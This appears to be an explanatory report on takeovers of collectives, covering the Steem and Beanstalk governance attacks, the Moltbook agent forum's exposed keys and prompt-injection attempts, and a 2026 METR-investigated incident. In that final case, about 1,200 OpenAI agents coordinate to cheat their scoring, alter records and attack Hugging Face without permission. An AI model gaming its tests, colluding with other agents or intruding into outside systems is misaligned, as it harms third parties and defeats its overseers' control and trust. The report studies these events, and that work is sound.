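The company Steemit ran a blogging site on the Steem blockchain, which was formally controlled by the people who held its tokens. Holders who lock up tokens get voting power, called Steem Power, and use it to elect witnesses, whose computers add new entries to the blockchain. According to *SteemOps* (2021), each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses, but only 21 witnesses, including the 20 with the most votes, have to agree on the entries. Witnesses also choose which software to run, so they can change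 the blockchain's rules.

Steemit owned a large block of tokens. A community member told The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, that the company had always said these were for bringing in users and building the community. On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain, Tron. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that on 24 February the witnesses changed the software so that the tokens of Steemit and Tron no longer counted in votes. On 2 March, it reports, three exchanges (Binance, Huobi and Poloniex) locked up tokens worth more than 42 million Steem Power and backed Steemit. Steemit's team then replaced all 20 leading witnesses with its own and made the excluded tokens count again, which in effect gave it control from that day.

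Two of Steem's voting rules made the takeover possible. Whoever held a token could vote with it, so exchanges could vote with tokens that belonged to their customers. Each voter also had 30 votes, and each vote carried the voter's full stake, so the larger side could win every seat. A bloc with 42 million tokens could give 42 million votes to each of its 20 candidates, while opponents with 40 million could give no candidate more than 40 million and would win nothing. If each token could have supported only one candidate, the same two sides would have won ten seats each.

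Huobi and Binance soon withdrew their votes and denied bribery, and some Steemit employees resigned, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved Binance's involvement because he thought it was a regular upgrade, and that Binance had taken no payment. The two sides then reached an impasse, according to CoinGape's *STEEM Hard Fork, Hive, Launches Successfully*, and one of the leading witnesses started a hard fork, a change of rules that splits off a separate blockchain. The new chain, Hive, began as a copy of the old one with a few upgrades. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) gave 20 March as the planned date.

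Steemit's team called the freezing of its votes "criminal and illegal". Sun called the witnesses hackers, and ForkLog quotes a reply that the community had elected them. Both sides used powers that the rules gave them. The witnesses changed the software, and the exchanges voted with tokens in their custody. The strongest reason to call the events of 2 March a takeover is that the exchanges' customers had not agreed to lend their votes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called it a "de facto bribe attack" in which the bribe was the convenience that exchanges offer their customers. His interpretation does not imply that anyone paid the exchanges.

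The case also shows that locking up voters' tokens is a weak safeguard when the winner can change the rules of the lock. Steem's rules kept locked tokens out of reach for 13 weeks, which should have made the exchanges cautious. But once Steemit's team was in control, it planned an emergency change to cut the wait to between one and three days.

The losing side could leave because a blockchain is easy to copy, but rescue workers who lost control of a fleet of drones could not copy the drones.

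### The Beanstalk vote, 2022

Beanstalk is a set of programs that issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a steady price. Its members governed it as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared funds through votes on a blockchain. The rules required two thirds of the votes to pass a proposal quickly. On 17 April 2022, one attacker effectively held that majority for about as long as it took to pass a proposal.

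*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes an attacker who borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which requires no security and is repaid within a single transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy enough voting power for a two-thirds majority, and an emergency function let that majority carry out a proposal at once.

According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker had to wait 24 hours after submitting the proposal before using Beanstalk's emergency function. But votes counted as soon as the attacker had them, so members could have read the proposal for a full day without seeing any sign of a majority behind it. Many DAOs instead count the votes that each member held at an earlier moment. This makes a loan that begins and ends in one transaction useless, because the borrower held nothing at that moment.

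The attack on Beanstalk did about $182 million of damage and earned the attacker about $76 million. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, reports that the developers offered a $1.8 million bounty for the return of 90% of the stolen funds, a small incentive compared with the profit. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers' auditor, the security firm Omniscia, blamed a flaw in the voting system and said the code in use differed from the code it had audited. The developers disputed that account.

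The programs ran as written. If the code is the only source of rules, the attacker won a vote and there was no takeover. Few members would accept that, since a loan that lasts one transaction gives the borrower no stake in the organisation's future. The Beanstalk case is good evidence that a high quorum fails when votes are cheap to get for a moment. It is weaker evidence about DAOs in general, because many already had the delay that Beanstalk lacked.

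### Moltbook, early 2026

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could watch, but only agents were supposed to post. In principle, each agent decided what to write within limits set by its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes these limits as text files, written by people, that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Owners could use them to direct an agent closely or give it a lot of freedom.

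For at least part of Moltbook's first days, anyone who found the forum's database could in effect control any agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the database lacked a basic access restriction. It exposed the login keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, so an outsider could have posted or sent messages as any of them. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that it would let anyone take control of the agents. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he had AI write all of the site's code.

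Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place at 01:00 the next morning. Outsiders could still edit existing posts for more than an hour after the site had blocked access to the agents' keys.

Outsiders could have used the flaw to act as any agent, but no hostile use has been confirmed. A research team at Wiz changed one post to a test message to prove that it could. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports no evidence that anybody exploited the data before the site secured it. That is only mildly reassuring, because a forged post would look like any other. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

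It is easier to show that owners steered their own agents. Many agents check the forum on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it makes the intervals uneven. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. Four gaps of 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average and give 1.3.

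Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he classed as influenced by people. The classes are rough, since an agent can also post unevenly when it has technical faults or when little on the forum matches its instructions. The scores were also unrelated to promotional language in the posts. Even a perfect measure of human influence would not show how many takeovers occurred, because an owner who prompts an agent is using control that the arrangement gives to owners.

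Some people tried to steer agents they did not own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to give other agents orders through posts, but the count does not show how many agents obeyed.

The site went offline for about 44 hours, cancelled every agent's login and restarted on 3 February. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This returned control to the owners, but Li reports that 75.4% of the agents he had classed as autonomous did not reappear in his data. Many of their owners may have stopped paying attention.

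Moltbook left control of its agents exposed, but no takeover has been proven. An agent's own instructions offer no protection if the platform accepts orders from anyone who holds the agent's key. The case is not evidence of agents seizing control from people, although the forum's most widely shared posts seemed to be about that. Li traced none of six such phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent.

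### OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. OpenAI formally controlled what the agents did, and each was supposed to work alone on one task, using only the method that the task allowed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened instead. METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group.

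About 1,200 agents found that they could leave one another notes through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the work was an attempt to get a passing score by cheating. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked.

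No single agent directed the group. An agent called PHASEONE[big] came closest in the early days, after another agent with the same task and a smaller remaining budget handed over its notes. By METR's estimate, PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over its active periods. METR traced assignments in 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that nine of the agents had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

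Other agents coordinated the attack and divided it into parts. Most of the agents that joined had their own reasons. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and mark every reason they found.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
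| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter showed any sign of acting on an assignment, so a chain of command explains little of the growth. A shared goal explains more, because agents stuck on tasks that can't be solved by the permitted method all needed a way round the scoring. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are of this kind.

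The group also developed rules about who could decide what. Agents named owners for shared work, and others could call for a hold or a veto. In one case, a file that only agent B was supposed to write disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D waited, announced a countdown, heard no veto and wrote the file itself, and B later thanked it. This approach worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. The Electric Elves project had a similar rule, under which an agent asks, waits for a limited time and then acts. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR found 429 signed messages, and at least one agent that apparently acted on a signature without checking it.

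More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face joined in, despite the rules. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR found one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The shared service, the unsolvable tasks and the scale of the experiment made this possible. Many agents ran at the same time, and some had budgets that lasted for days. OpenAI had replaced the shared service with a fresh copy on 6 July after an outage, which erased an earlier board. But new runs began on 7 July, and by 17:00 UTC the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that set up the main board that evening did not know that another already existed. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which may have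 made them more willing to take orders from each other. METR could not investigate this.

The attack faded when many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The group continued without these coordinators. Another agent was coordinating work on 13 July, and a new set of agents found the board after that date.

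The agents gained control over parts of Hugging Face's systems without permission, which is a takeover on any reading. Control over the agents themselves is harder to classify, because it moved away from OpenAI's instructions but no agent ended up with it. The leader in the groundwater experiment wrote more than half of its team's instructions to named teammates, whereas PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise against their instructions without a leader who commands all of them, but weak evidence about what one determined agent could do to a group.

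The evidence has other limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR did not check the table's classifications in detail. About 7% of the transcripts contain records that agents had altered, though all the alterations METR found were small tests. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential material, but METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the report.

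In a summary published the day after the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. He also lists what the investigation left out, including OpenAI's safeguards and the intrusion into its own systems, which continued after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR wants a fuller inquiry after incidents like this one, to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

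### What a list of cases leaves out

These four events became public because someone lost money, found an open database or noticed an intrusion. Failed attempts are less likely to be reported, though they are easier to find on a blockchain, where anyone can read the votes. Feichtinger and colleagues include some in their survey.

In November 2023, an attacker nearly took control of Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing investments, by buying its tokens and proposing to transfer its remaining funds to himself. Members narrowly voted this down. Six days later, a second attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote. The members' only defence was an earlier proposal that would have put the money permanently out of everyone's reach. This threat led the attacker to withdraw in return for about $10,000. Both attackers bought their votes on the open market and held them for hours, so a rule against flash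 loans would not have stopped them.

The known cases leave out takeovers that nobody noticed. Feichtinger and colleagues describe designs for buying votes without other members detecting it. They know of none in use, but one that worked would be hard to find. On Moltbook, nobody can now tell which early posts were forged. Where people look for problems also affects what they find. In the survey, security audits concentrated on faults in the code, while most real incidents exploited human or economic weaknesses.

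Calculating the rate of takeovers requires a count of the collectives in which one could have happened, even if the list of takeovers is complete. The survey covers 28 real incidents. If they had happened over eight years among 500 organisations, the rate would be 0.7% a year for each organisation. Among 5,000 organisations it would be 0.07%. If observers missed three takeovers out of four, both rates would be four times as high. For AI agents, nobody has published the number of collectives at risk or the share of takeovers that observers miss.
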